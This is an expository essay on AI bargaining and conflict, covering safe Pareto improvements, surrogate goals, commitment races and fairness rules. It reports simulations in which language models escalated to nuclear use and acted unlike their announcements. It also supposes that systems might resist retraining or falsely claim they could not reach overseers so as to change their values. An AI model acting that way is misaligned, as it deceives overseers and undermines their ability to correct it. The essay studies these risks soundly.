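More intelligence may help less with avoiding conflict than with other problems. As a system gets better at Go, it beats humans more easily, but a copy of itself remains just as hard to beat. Avoiding conflict with equally capable rivals could be similar, because more capable agents find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more than their share.

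AI systems could put off the dangerous decisions. Kokotajlo suggests that an AGI could avoid thinking in detail about what its rivals might commit to until it had studied commitment races in general and found a strategy with good properties. It would learn the theory before the particular facts that might make it give in. A researcher who works on SPIs proposed a similar compromise, in which people mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AI systems but make sure safeguards such as SPIs are in place before it is too late. Kokotajlo agreed with this too. Both proposals defer most of the theory, but somebody has to understand the problem early enough to tell a system what to postpone.

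How much a head start on the theory helps depends on how close together the theory and the first dangerous commitment would otherwise come. Suppose each is equally likely to come at any time in the next four years, independently of the other. The theory is then too late half the time, and bringing it forward by six months would reduce this to about 38%. But the dates may be closely linked, because the same progress in AI brings both nearer. If the theory always came within six months of the commitment, bringing it forward by six months would always make it early enough.

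Six months of human research would not make the theory arrive six months earlier if AI systems could later repeat the work in an afternoon. The research could make it arrive that much earlier if nobody would otherwise have asked the systems to study the problem until after the first commitments, or if reviewers would have needed those months to learn the subject.

### When a system cannot ask

An intent-aligned system could avoid some of these dangers by consulting its overseers before it commits to anything. *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022), the essay in which Clifton and colleagues discuss delegating research to AI assistants, considers how this could fail. It focuses on "unendorsed" conflict, which a system's human principal would not have endorsed on reflection at the time of deployment. Intent-aligned systems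 end up in such a conflict only if consultation fails to prevent it and the systems either lack some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstand their overseers' preferences.

If these failures were independent, a system that misjudged 10% of its important bargains and failed to consult on 10% of them would make an uncorrected mistake in 1%. But a commitment race makes both failures more likely at once, because a system that has to commit quickly has less time to think or consult. If it failed to consult on half of the bargains it misjudged, it would make an uncorrected mistake in 5%.

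Even without a deadline, a rival could make a commitment while A waited for an answer, or A might not realise that it should ask about a commitment.

Overseers might also have no useful answer to give. The essay distinguishes people's preferences about outcomes, such as how bad a conflict would be, from their preferences about how to reflect on a complicated bargaining problem. Most overseers could say at once that they would rather lose 20 units than fight a war, but fewer could say whether their system should make an exception for rivals that have already committed themselves. They might have only minutes to decide. Clifton and colleagues suggest research towards a manual on how overseers should train their systems to avoid failures of cooperation. It might include instructions to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. Developers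 would need the manual before they trained the systems, but it could be useful long before anyone had a complete theory of conflict.

### Promises that others can check

An AI system that has the theory in time may still need others to believe its promises. Two systems could cooperate by making their choices depend on each other's source code, and DiGiovanni points out that this doesn't require an unusual decision theory. But each would have to confirm that the code it had read was the code the other was running, and that nobody else would act on the other's behalf. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post gave the example of a driver who throws away her steering wheel but has a friend ready to replace it. DiGiovanni says existing proposals for limiting the damage from incompatible demands are promising but have problems with incentives and credibility.

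Aggressive commitments can do harm even if nobody can verify them, but a promise to cooperate achieves little unless the other side believes it. AI systems may therefore be able to make destructive commitments well before they can make useful cooperative ones.

Automated researchers might quickly design good verification methods, but people would still have to implement them. Rival companies would have to agree to inspections, protect their secrets and perhaps install new hardware, and much of this would take months or years however fast AI systems could think. This is a better argument for starting early on verification than for proving more theorems about rational agents. But the people who build verification tools will still need some theory to know which promises to check. For example, inspectors might confirm that a system will never strike first but miss that it has already committed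 itself to demanding 70 units.

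## Whether earlier choices could block the use of later theory

AI systems could work out in time how to avoid a conflict and still be unable to use the solution because of something their developers or predecessors had already done. Researchers have studied this danger most closely for safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to bargaining that leave every agent at least as well off, whatever its original strategy. SPIs require unusually little of the agents, who don't have to agree on what is fair or give up any of their demands. If early choices can block SPIs, they can probably block more demanding methods too.

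### How a safe Pareto improvement works

*Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduces the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each government trusts a commission's judgement more than its own, so it lets the commission decide whether to send the army to demand the desert.

| | Bobbesia refrains | Bobbesia demands |
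|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland refrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | −3, −3 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Either country could send an unarmed leader instead of an army, but an armed rival would then invade that country, so neither will disarm alone.

Both governments can do better by coordinating. Each publicly orders its commission not to send the army and to decide only whether its leader should demand the desert. Each also tells its commission to treat a clash between the two leaders as worth −3, although it is worth 1 to each country. These orders apply only if the other government gives the same ones.

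The commissions now face the same numbers as before, so Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that they should make the same choices. Where they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless dispute, and in every other case the countries get the same result as before. If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the SPI prevents a war in one case out of 16 and raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the governments don't need to know how often their commissions would have fought, because the change can't leave them worse off.

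Formally, let Π(Γ) be the outcome when the representatives play a game Γ, and let *u* give the payoffs to the players they represent. A new game Γ<sup>s</sup> is an SPI on Γ if, with certainty, *u*(Π(Γ<sup>s</sup>)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ)) for every player. The desert example assumes that the representatives never choose an option if another one is better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

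A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes the added goal as a "meaningless" honeypot for threats.

Suppose B threatens to wreck A's power station unless A hands over some computing time. A gives in 70% of the time. When A refuses, B carries out the threat, and A loses 100 units of value while B loses 10. A now builds a successor that also wants to keep a worthless file, and that responds to threats against the file exactly as it would to threats against the power station. If B would lose only 9 units by deleting the file, B does better to threaten the file. The successor still gives in 70% of the time, but in the other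 30% of cases A loses the file instead of the power station.

The successor must not become harder to threaten, because if it gave in to only half of the threats against the file, B would go back to threatening the power station. In his 2026 agenda for research on SPIs, DiGiovanni calls a policy concession-equivalent if it responds equally to both kinds of threat. If B doubts that A's policy has this property, A can make the surrogate threat more attractive by responding to it as it would to the original threat, even when the surrogate threat takes B far fewer resources to carry out. But A may not know how large that difference has to be, since, as Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive the different threats are.

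Agents can also agree on what to do if bargaining fails. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) define an SPI more broadly, as any transformation of the agents' strategies that guarantees a Pareto improvement. They build one using "renegotiation", in which each agent keeps its original strategy, including its demands, but adds a fallback. If two agents with fallbacks would otherwise end up in conflict, each proposes a less harmful outcome, and they accept it if their proposals match.

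DiGiovanni gives the example of two agents negotiating over the values of a successor superintelligence. A will demand a 50% share for its own values no matter what. B will demand 80% and trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so the device goes off. If both agents add fallbacks, they still make the same demands and fail to agree, but each then proposes that they both attempt a takeover without using doomsday devices, and they do so because their proposals match.

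Suppose that winning everything is worth 100 to each agent, and that losing, mutual ruin and doomsday are each worth 0. If each agent has a 40% chance of winning the takeover contest, with a 20% chance that both are ruined, each now expects 40 instead of the 0 from doomsday, even though they never settled whether 50% or 80% was fairer. The contest could still be terrible for everyone else. A gentler fallback would be to simulate the war and honour the result. This resembles single combat, in which two champions fought on behalf of their armies, and which DiGiovanni mentions as a historical precedent for SPIs.

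### When harmless conflict invites larger demands

An SPI makes the agents better off than their original strategies would have, but without the SPI they might have chosen different original strategies.

In the demand game, each agent gets 70 if it alone insists, 30 if it alone yields, 50 if both yield and nothing if both insist. Suppose a fallback gives each agent 20 when both insist. If A thinks B is 50% likely to yield, then without the fallback A expects 35 from insisting and 40 from yielding, so it yields. With the fallback, A expects 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 20 = 45 from insisting, so it insists. If B reasons the same way, each gets 20, whereas without the fallback both would have yielded and got 50.

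DiGiovanni compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If B foresees that A will insist because of the fallback, B will refuse to take part. He calls this incentive lock-out. Both agents can still use the SPI, but B no longer has a reason to.

A surrogate goal could prevent this if A adopts it early enough. Suppose A builds a successor that minds the harmless collision as much as it would mind a real one. The successor values a collision at 0 instead of 20, so at 50% it yields, as A would have without an SPI. But if A fixes the demand before adding the surrogate goal, it chooses the demand knowing that a collision will really leave it with 20. Oesterheld therefore argues that agents should adopt surrogate goals before deciding whether to make other commitments. DiGiovanni thinks this is arguably right but not settled.

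This order is a problem for deferral because people may influence a system's demands long before it bargains, perhaps without thinking of themselves as making a bargaining commitment. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to have an AI manage his resources in 20 years. It would be a problem if, in the meantime, he made many decisions differently, including how to train his AI systems, because he expected to use surrogate goals. A company might likewise train a tougher negotiator because it expected failed negotiations to be harmless, and Aliceland might appoint a more hawkish commission if it knew that no army would march.

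However, people who have never heard of SPIs can't raise their demands in anticipation of them, so this kind of incentive lock-out becomes a danger only once SPIs are known well enough for people or AI systems to plan for them. It would therefore be risky to tell developers that SPIs will make conflict less harmful without also telling them how to set their demands.

Researchers have not agreed on how independent of the SPI an agent's demands need to be. DiGiovanni describes two possible conditions:

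- **Participation independence:** A makes the same demands as it would have made if B had not taken part in the SPI.
- **Foreknowledge independence:** A makes the same demands as it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that B would not take part.

In DiGiovanni's notation, *p*<sub>A</sub> is the strategy to which A applies the SPI. Participation independence requires *p*<sub>A</sub> to be the strategy A would have chosen if B had actually used its original strategy. Foreknowledge independence requires *p*<sub>A</sub> to be the strategy A would have chosen if A had *believed* that B would use its original strategy. Both also require the SPI to leave A's demands unchanged. DiGiovanni calls these working definitions and is not confident he will keep them.

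The demand game shows why the difference matters. Suppose A expects B to accept the fallback, and so decides to insist whether or not B accepts. A satisfies participation independence, because B's decision no longer affects A's demand. Given that demand, B loses nothing by accepting, and if it insists too, it gets 20 instead of 0. That is the argument that participation independence is enough. But A would have yielded if it had known beforehand that B would refuse, so A violates foreknowledge independence. If B had been known never to use SPIs, both would have yielded and B would have got 50. If agents can gain such a reputation before their rivals set their demands, some will have a reason to do so.

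In the 2024 proof about when agents prefer SPIs, the agents choose their strategies independently, so B cannot influence A's demand. Participation independence and the proof's assumptions about beliefs are then enough. DiGiovanni finds the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, though he says some SPI researchers consider it important. Foreknowledge independence does have a practical advantage. If a developer adds an SPI but keeps its system's demands as they would have been without it, the SPI does not make conflict more likely, even if every rival refuses to take part.

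*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a scheme that early commitments could spoil in a similar way. Two players are in a game of Chicken. If one dares and the other swerves, the one who dares gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they crash and lose 9 each. The players agree to choose by handing in tokens marked "dare" or "swerve" and never to crash. They arrange payments so that each ends up with the payoff their tokens would have produced in the original game, and an outsider gets whatever is left over. Nothing is left over unless both tokens are marked "dare". In that case, the players get 6 in total from the game but must end up with −18 in total, so the outsider receives 24.

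They sell the right to this money in advance and split the price. If each player dares one time in six, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, both dare one time in 36. The right is therefore worth 24/36, or two thirds of a unit. Each player gets a third of a unit, which raises the average payoff from 2.67 to 3. The price is the same whatever the tokens show, so the players have no new reason to dare.

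The scheme works only if the players have made no other commitments before the sale. Suppose A had already bound itself to dare every time while B still dared one time in six. If the buyer knew this, it would pay up to 4, of which A would get 2. A's average payoff would rise to 4.67, while B's would fall to 1.33, half of what B would have got without either the scheme or A's commitment. B would be wise to refuse the scheme if it suspected that A had made such a commitment.

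### Rules and machines that leave no room

DiGiovanni uses the term "implementation lock-out" for cases where an agent may want to use an SPI but an earlier decision has removed the option. His main example is a ban on changing values without human approval, which also stops the agent from adopting a surrogate goal when nobody is left to approve it.

Such a ban might do less damage than it appears to, because an agent can deflect threats without changing what it values. DiGiovanni notes that the agent only has to respond to surrogate threats as it would to real ones. But rivals would then have to trust the agent's policy for responding to threats, and he suggests that they might find a modified goal easier to verify. The ban could therefore rule out the version of the method that rivals are most likely to believe.

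A machine, like a rule, can be too inflexible to allow a fallback. In the doomsday example, B can demand 80% and still have a fallback, because renegotiation doesn't change that demand. But a device that goes off after any refusal, and has no exception for a fallback, would rule one out. B could easily include an exception while designing the device, but perhaps not after switching it on.

A developer could also rule out an SPI by forbidding payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld modify their game of Chicken so that A gets 6 instead of 5 when it dares and B swerves. Most earlier SPI methods do not work in this game, but an SPI becomes possible if the players can pay each other. It would leave B's payoffs unchanged and improve A's in every case except where A already gets 6. For instance, A would lose 6 instead of 9 when both dare.

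Such cases appear to be common, at least among artificial games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine options per player, and checked which kinds of SPI existed in each game. Adding payments to the token method made SPIs substantially more common and more valuable than they were under earlier methods. A company that forbade its AI system to transfer money to rivals, perhaps to prevent fraud, would unintentionally remove the SPIs that depend on payments. The experiment doesn't show how often such a rule would matter in practice, because real conflicts differ from randomly generated games.

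Secrecy could have the same effect, because many SPIs require agents to verify each other's strategies, and a company may prevent this by keeping its system's code and training confidential. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) develops SPIs from commitments that others can verify after the fact, which may require less access to a rival's code. But openness also has dangers. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that agents who can read one another's decision procedures can verify cooperative commitments, but may also find aggressive ones more credible and therefore more attractive.

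Developers can't avoid all these problems by telling their systems to commit to nothing. DiGiovanni raises the possibility that an agent has less reason to accept an SPI once its counterpart has made a commitment. If so, an agent that waits too long could lose the chance to benefit from one.

### Bargaining habits from training

A company could make later methods harder to use just by training its system to bargain in a certain way. One argument for acting early assumes that superintelligences will descend from today's language models. They may then enter their first important negotiations with habits from training that they have never examined. On this argument, people could still choose a good bargaining rule and train enough prominent systems to follow it that later systems would treat it as the obvious convention. They would have to do this before companies finalise the training data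 for the systems that will eventually hold power.

The argument requires models to have bargaining dispositions, meaning settled tendencies to demand, concede, threaten or retaliate in certain ways. It also requires those dispositions to survive later training. The evidence for the first requirement is better than the evidence for the second.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a simulation called Project Kahn. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns, with six games for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to full nuclear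 war. Payne scored the actions from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions. The simulation had a small chance of replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew the change was an accident.

Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and the models never chose any of them, even when they were losing. The most accommodating action they took was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

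The models also differed from one another. In one scenario, about the credibility of an alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear attack and ended after 16 turns, while GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Claude's actions usually matched its announcements when little was at stake, but often went further once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time.

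GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 against other models | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 (nuclear posturing) | 900 (above a strategic nuclear threat) |

If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, all six wins would fall among the eight deadline games only about 3% of the time. But Payne notes that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the change. Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose less extreme actions that the accident rule turned into full nuclear war.

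These results are a reason not to judge a model's disposition from a few calm conversations. Someone who had seen only the games without deadlines would have called GPT-5.2 passive. The results also suggest that developers need to know how a model's behaviour changes with its circumstances, since GPT-5.2 had no fixed level of aggression to measure.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that human raters prefer. Raters may favour peaceful answers, and the resulting restraint may hold until the model faces certain defeat. He presents this as a hypothesis, because he has no access to OpenAI's training details and other explanations are possible. The prompts may also explain some of the aggression. They described one leader as unpredictable and, in some scenarios, the rising power's opportunity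 as one that might not come again.

The simulation doesn't show whether the models would refuse an SPI. Their announcements weren't binding, so neither side could commit to a milder form of conflict. A model that never concedes could still accept a fallback, as B can in the doomsday example without lowering its demand. But it might mistake the fallback for a concession. In one game, Claude reasoned that if it backed down, every rival would see that sustained pressure could defeat its resolve. A system that applied the same reasoning to any offer to limit the fighting would turn down an SPI that would leave it no worse off. DiGiovanni lists Project Kahn among the settings where researchers could test how models handle SPIs.

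Payne's comparison with an earlier experiment is the closest thing to evidence that these habits last. In 2025, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had language models play tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and collected nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models stayed cooperative even when this was disastrous for them, and Claude was more flexible. Payne found striking parallels in the nuclear games, even though those games used a later generation of models.

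The similarity could arise because a company reuses much of its data and many of its methods from one generation to the next, which would reproduce a habit even if the habit were easy to change. Payne did not retrain any of the models to see which tendencies remained, so his results don't show how hard it would be to remove one. They also don't show whether a more capable system would keep habits that it had the time and ability to examine. Current models may play a Prisoner's Dilemma and a nuclear crisis in similar styles, but a future system may negotiate over the design of its successor quite differently.

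### How much later systems could undo

Retraining may be easy. In the Kimi experiment, a little training was enough to shift a language model's preference between decision theories. If a company could change a bargaining habit with as little training, bad examples in the original training data would not matter much. The company could then apply later theory for as long as it controlled its system and knew what to correct.

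The experiment also shows how easily training could introduce a bad habit by accident, since the training scenarios never mentioned decision theory. A company that tests its system only for politeness and honesty might not notice that the system treats every fallback as a surrender. A very capable system might also resist retraining to remove the habit, just as it might resist a change to its decision theory.

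Retraining is less useful against incentive lock-out. Suppose a company has trained its system to insist because the company expects collisions to be harmless. Adding a surrogate goal later would not remove the inflated demand. The company would also have to let the system choose its demand again with the surrogate goal in place, and then convince rivals that the old expectations no longer influenced that choice. If the company had also built factories or signed contracts expecting to get the larger share, those decisions would be harder to undo than the training.

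Most commitments may be reversible too. Companies can change a usage policy or a system's instructions quickly, and many early decisions about AI bargaining will probably take these forms. The commitments that matter most in a conflict are less likely to be reversible, because a threat is not very effective if its maker can easily withdraw it. But an irreversible commitment, such as B's demand for 80%, prevents renegotiation only if it also prevents B from adding a fallback.

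An AI system might create such a commitment in haste, especially in a commitment race, or through a plausible mistake. DiGiovanni describes how a system could reason that it should never make its demand conditional, because rivals who saw that it would back down when demands clashed would demand more. That is a reasonable argument against promising to back down, but not against renegotiation, in which B still demands 80% and only leaves the doomsday device off. A system that missed this difference might deliberately leave out the exception for renegotiation that would have saved it.

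DiGiovanni expects that advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, though he considers this "arguably not overwhelmingly likely". This is a substantial concession to the case for deferral, given that he works on the problem. He still thinks it is worth making SPIs more likely, because the conflicts they could prevent would be so destructive. Systems might also fail to implement an SPI before a conflict breaks out, even if no earlier choice had ruled it out.

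He is also cautious about what developers should do. Most of the danger may come from commitment races, which are hard to influence, or from mistakes that AI systems would avoid if they knew more about SPIs. Attempts to prevent lock-out could also have large harmful side effects. DiGiovanni thinks an exception for surrogate goals when a system can't reach a human would add very little risk of misalignment. Even so, a system that wanted to change its values for other reasons might falsely claim that it couldn't reach anyone or that the change was a surrogate goal. The developer would need a way to check both claims, perhaps by specifying the permitted surrogate goal in advance.

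A developer can write that exception today without settling any open question in the theory of SPIs. Foreknowledge independence is harder to protect because researchers don't yet know whether it is necessary. By the time they find out, people who expect to use SPIs may already have let that expectation influence how they train their systems. Until then, developers could set their systems' demands as if no SPI would be available, which satisfies the stricter condition in case it turns out to matter.

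## Whether having the theory is enough to avoid conflict

AI systems could have the theory in time, be free to use it, and still fight. Two parties can use the theory to identify which agreements would leave both better off than conflict, but it may not give them a reason to accept the same one.

### When several agreements are good

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining problems from collective action problems. The Prisoner's Dilemma is mostly a collective action problem. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so they only need a way to make each one's cooperation depend on the other's, which better technology may provide. In a bargaining problem, the parties prefer different agreements, and several of these are efficient, meaning no alternative gives one party more without giving the other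 less. Each party's obstacle is the other party, which may also be growing more capable.

Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), illustrates the problem of choosing among good agreements with two people who want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. In his version of the game, Stravinsky gives them more total enjoyment and Bach divides the enjoyment more equally, so each can defend their preference on principle. Torges doubts that a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev would have been certain to settle the Cuban Missile Crisis, because choosing among good agreements is not mainly a matter of skill.

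AI systems that are each trained to be fair can still fail to cooperate if they learn different versions of fairness. Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020) describes a repeated game of Chicken in which one player has more to gain than the other. If the players take turns getting their preferred outcome, one averages 1.75 and the other 0.5. They could instead use one outcome twelve times for every seven times they use the other, which gives both the same average. If two companies each trained a population of agents on a different one of these plans, the agents could cooperate perfectly within their own population and still do terribly when the two populations met.

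Differences in belief can have the same effect. Clifton considers a target that can't tell whether a threatener has committed itself to carrying out its threat. Suppose the target loses 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat is carried out. It should give in if it thinks the chance of a real commitment is above 20%. The threatener believes the target puts that chance at 40% and will therefore give in, so it commits itself and makes the threat. The target actually puts the chance at 10% and refuses, so the threatener carries out the threat. Both reasoned correctly from what they believed. If they had shared the same estimate and known that they shared it, either the target would have given in or the threatener would not have made the threat.

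An agent could avoid conflict by accepting any efficient agreement that anyone proposed. But others would then offer it very little, and Torges expects that developers would not tolerate such a system.

### Demanding a fair share

A popular proposal is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair offers just often enough that nobody gains by making them, as in Yudkowsky's rule for dividing $10. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy.

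Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* extends the idea to agents that honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. Alice thinks 12 each is fair, but Bob thinks the fair result is 11 for her and 13 for him. If she accepted his version, other agents would have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favoured themselves. But she can safely accept 10 for herself and 11 for Bob, because that gives him less than the 12 he would get under her rule. Both agents still get more than the 8 they would get by always defecting.

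In the comments, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each agent should instead get what the other considers fair for it. Alice would get 11 and Bob 12, which is better for both. Another commenter replied that Bob would then lose nothing by understating what Alice deserves, since his opinion would affect only her score. The lost points therefore give each agent a reason not to skew its idea of fairness.

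Yudkowsky acknowledges that he assumes a "magical" definition of the fair result and asks only how an agent should use it. Without a shared definition, how much agents lose depends on how far apart their ideas of fairness are. In his example, they lose 3 points out of 24. If their ideas of fairness are badly skewed, they may fail to compromise and end up defecting.

As DiGiovanni argued, the Fair Policy prevents conflict only if virtually all capable agents adopt it with the same notion of fairness, or if the counterpart adapts to it. He finds neither condition plausible. Alice refuses to adapt her demand to Bob's because he could then exploit her, so she can't be very confident that Bob will adapt his to hers.

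"Virtually all" has to mean a very large majority. Suppose that Alice and Bob must divide 100 units and there are two respectable rules for doing so. Rule A gives more to the party with more computing power, so Alice gets 60 and Bob gets 40. Rule B gives more to the party with less, so Alice gets 40 and Bob gets 60. Each agent demands its share under the rule it follows, and if the demands exceed 100, both get nothing. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of following rule A, then 9% of the time Alice follows A while Bob follows B, so both demand 60 and get nothing. In another 9% of cases, both demand only 40 and leave 20 units unclaimed.

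### How far capable agents might converge

There are good reasons to expect better agreement than this. DiGiovanni himself does not expect very aggressive demands to be the norm, since more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand, and he notes that evolution tends to favour symmetrical notions of fairness. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, agents that skew their idea of fairness in either direction do worse, which should push them towards a shared idea of it.

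Interstice, the commenter who argued for leaving these problems to AI systems, added that agents don't have to think alike to make compatible demands. Alice might read Bob's code and see that he will refuse a high demand. She might also learn from experience that most agents accept only a roughly fair division.

DiGiovanni agrees that both are possible, but replies that if an agent adapts to what it reads, the other side has a reason to commit to a high demand, as in any commitment race. And if Alice has learned that some agents are committed to high demands, insisting strictly on fairness becomes risky for her.

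Selection might still favour one way of bargaining over the rest, but which way works best depends on whom an agent meets, just as the best side of the road to drive on depends on which side other drivers use. Two systems could each learn from thousands of smaller negotiations with different counterparts and draw different lessons, each correct in the setting where it was learned.

In a 2026 post, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni answers three further arguments for expecting agents to forecast each other well enough to avoid clashes:

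- **They can learn from each other's past behaviour.** Formal results show that rational players can learn their way to an equilibrium under some conditions. But Bob's past choices reflected beliefs that he has since revised, and the earlier disputes may have mattered much less than this one, so Alice doesn't know how to extrapolate from them.
- **They can predict each other by introspection.** This works for agents that reason in closely similar ways. DiGiovanni thinks it more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, with accurate prediction only inside each cluster.
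- **Real agents already behave as equilibrium models predict.** People often don't, even in games far simpler than a negotiation between AI systems that can make conditional commitments.

Studies of people suggest that fairness varies with upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. In a study by Henrich and colleagues that Torges cites, average offers from Western university students usually ranged from 42% to 48%, while those in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. In most studies of games between cultures, people cooperated less than they did within a culture, but Torges treats this as weak evidence, since distrust of strangers would also explain it.

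Differences of this kind don't always show in the results. Qian, Zhu, Horton and colleagues (2025) found that people and language models did about equally well in bargaining but used different strategies. A developer that checks only how well its system does could therefore miss a difference that matters when the system meets a new counterpart.

All this gives more reason to expect the two sides to converge on something roughly fair than on one exact rule. With a scheme like Yudkowsky's, rough agreement might be enough to keep most losses small. But both sides have to use the same scheme, and DiGiovanni points out that one side may refuse it, just as it may refuse an SPI, because making a failure to agree less harmful could encourage the other side to demand more.

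### Bargaining with better tools

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni asks what happens when agents have much better means of making commitments than people do. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. This removes two causes of conflict on Clifton's list and leaves miscoordination.

Each agent chooses a program, which is a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if bargaining fails. A program can take the other agent's program into account. Alice's might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half and fight if he disagrees. The moment when each agent first knows which program the other has chosen is called *T*. Before *T*, an agent can do three kinds of things:

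1. It can commit itself to limits on its program, such as never accepting less than 50%, or hand later decisions to a successor with a particular decision theory.
2. It can open or close a channel, such as a trusted server, through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
3. It can prepare, by thinking longer or by developing better ways to commit.

After *T*, the agents bargain according to their programs. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob has locked in a demand for 70%, they fail to agree, and each does whatever it had planned for that case.

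The model does not assume that the agents maximize expected utility, share a decision theory or commit at the same time. It also doesn't assume that they know each other's commitments before *T*, so it doesn't imply that they will reach an equilibrium. It leaves out reputation, because only two agents interact, and it leaves out choices by human developers. Both omissions could make the model too pessimistic.

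Agents with such tools may still fail to make their demands compatible. DiGiovanni considers three ways Bob might try to make his demand compatible with Alice's. The simplest is to look at her program before he chooses his own. But Alice can write her program to demand more if Bob has looked, because an agent that looks is probably planning to adapt. Suppose looking would therefore leave Bob with 35 units. If he instead demands 50 without looking, he gets 50 if her demand is compatible and nothing otherwise. Not looking is better for him if he thinks the chance of compatibility is above 70%. At 80%, not looking gets him 40 units on average, so he accepts a 20% risk of conflict.

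Bob could also choose a program without looking and have it lower its demand whenever the two programs clash. Alice can then write a clause that demands more from such programs, which leaves Bob with much the same choice. Finally, he could rely on the two of them thinking alike, so that his choosing a fair demand would be strong evidence that she would too. Besides sharing a decision theory, they would have to describe the problem in the same way, notice the same evidence and take the same shortcuts in their reasoning.

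A commenter on Clifton's 2020 post argued that such failures arise only when agents don't know who their partner is, and that results should be fairly good if even one agent knows. But Bob, who can choose whether to look, may do better by staying ignorant.

DiGiovanni argues that these abilities don't guarantee compatible demands. He doesn't claim that conflict is inevitable or that risking it is always rational. SPIs could make a clash between Alice and Bob less destructive without any agreement on what is fair, but their demands would still be incompatible. Even if both had studied this whole analysis, Bob would still have to choose between a safe 35 and a gamble worth 40.

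### Choosing the rule for choosing

If Alice and Bob know that they follow different rules, they could try to agree on one before they bargain. But rule A gives Alice 20 units more than rule B does, so Torges argues that they would have to bargain over the rule itself. They would need another rule to settle this, and they could disagree about that rule too.

Alice and Bob could choose between the two rules with a coin toss, which is worth 50 to each of them, but they might still bargain over the odds. Alice could ask for a lottery with an 80% chance of rule A, which is worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56 to her and 44 to Bob, and argue that she contributed more to the resource. Bob could ask for the reverse because he needs the resource more.

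The regress may still leave them closer to peace than they were at the start. When Alice had to choose between insisting on 60 and settling for 40, insisting was worth the risk of getting nothing if she thought Bob was more than 67% likely to give way. When the choice is between 56 and 44, she needs to be more than 79% confident. Each concession reduces what she can gain by insisting, and she still gets nothing if Bob refuses. But neither party has to make the first concession, and one that has already committed itself to a rule may be unable to.

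### Not knowing whom a rule favours

Torges concludes that today's developers may be better placed to solve the problem than the more capable agents that succeed them, because the developers know less. They are unsure what they will want, how strong their systems will be, and how any particular arrangement would turn out for them, but they can be much more certain that a catastrophic conflict would be bad.

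| Value of each result | Rule A | Rule B | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Alice, who knows her position | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| To Bob, who knows his position | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| To a developer who thinks either position equally likely | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Alice and Bob disagree about the rules, but two developers have no reason to if each thinks their system is equally likely to end up in Alice's position or Bob's. Either rule is worth 50 more to them than failure, and they only have to talk to each other and pick the same one.

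The developers don't have to be completely ignorant of which system will have more computing power. If a developer thinks its system has a probability *p* of having more, rule A is worth 40 + 20*p* to it and rule B is worth 60 − 20*p*. At 55%, rule A is worth 51 and rule B 49. The developer would then have to be more than 96% sure that the other would give way to risk failure by insisting on rule A, whereas Alice had to be only 67% sure.

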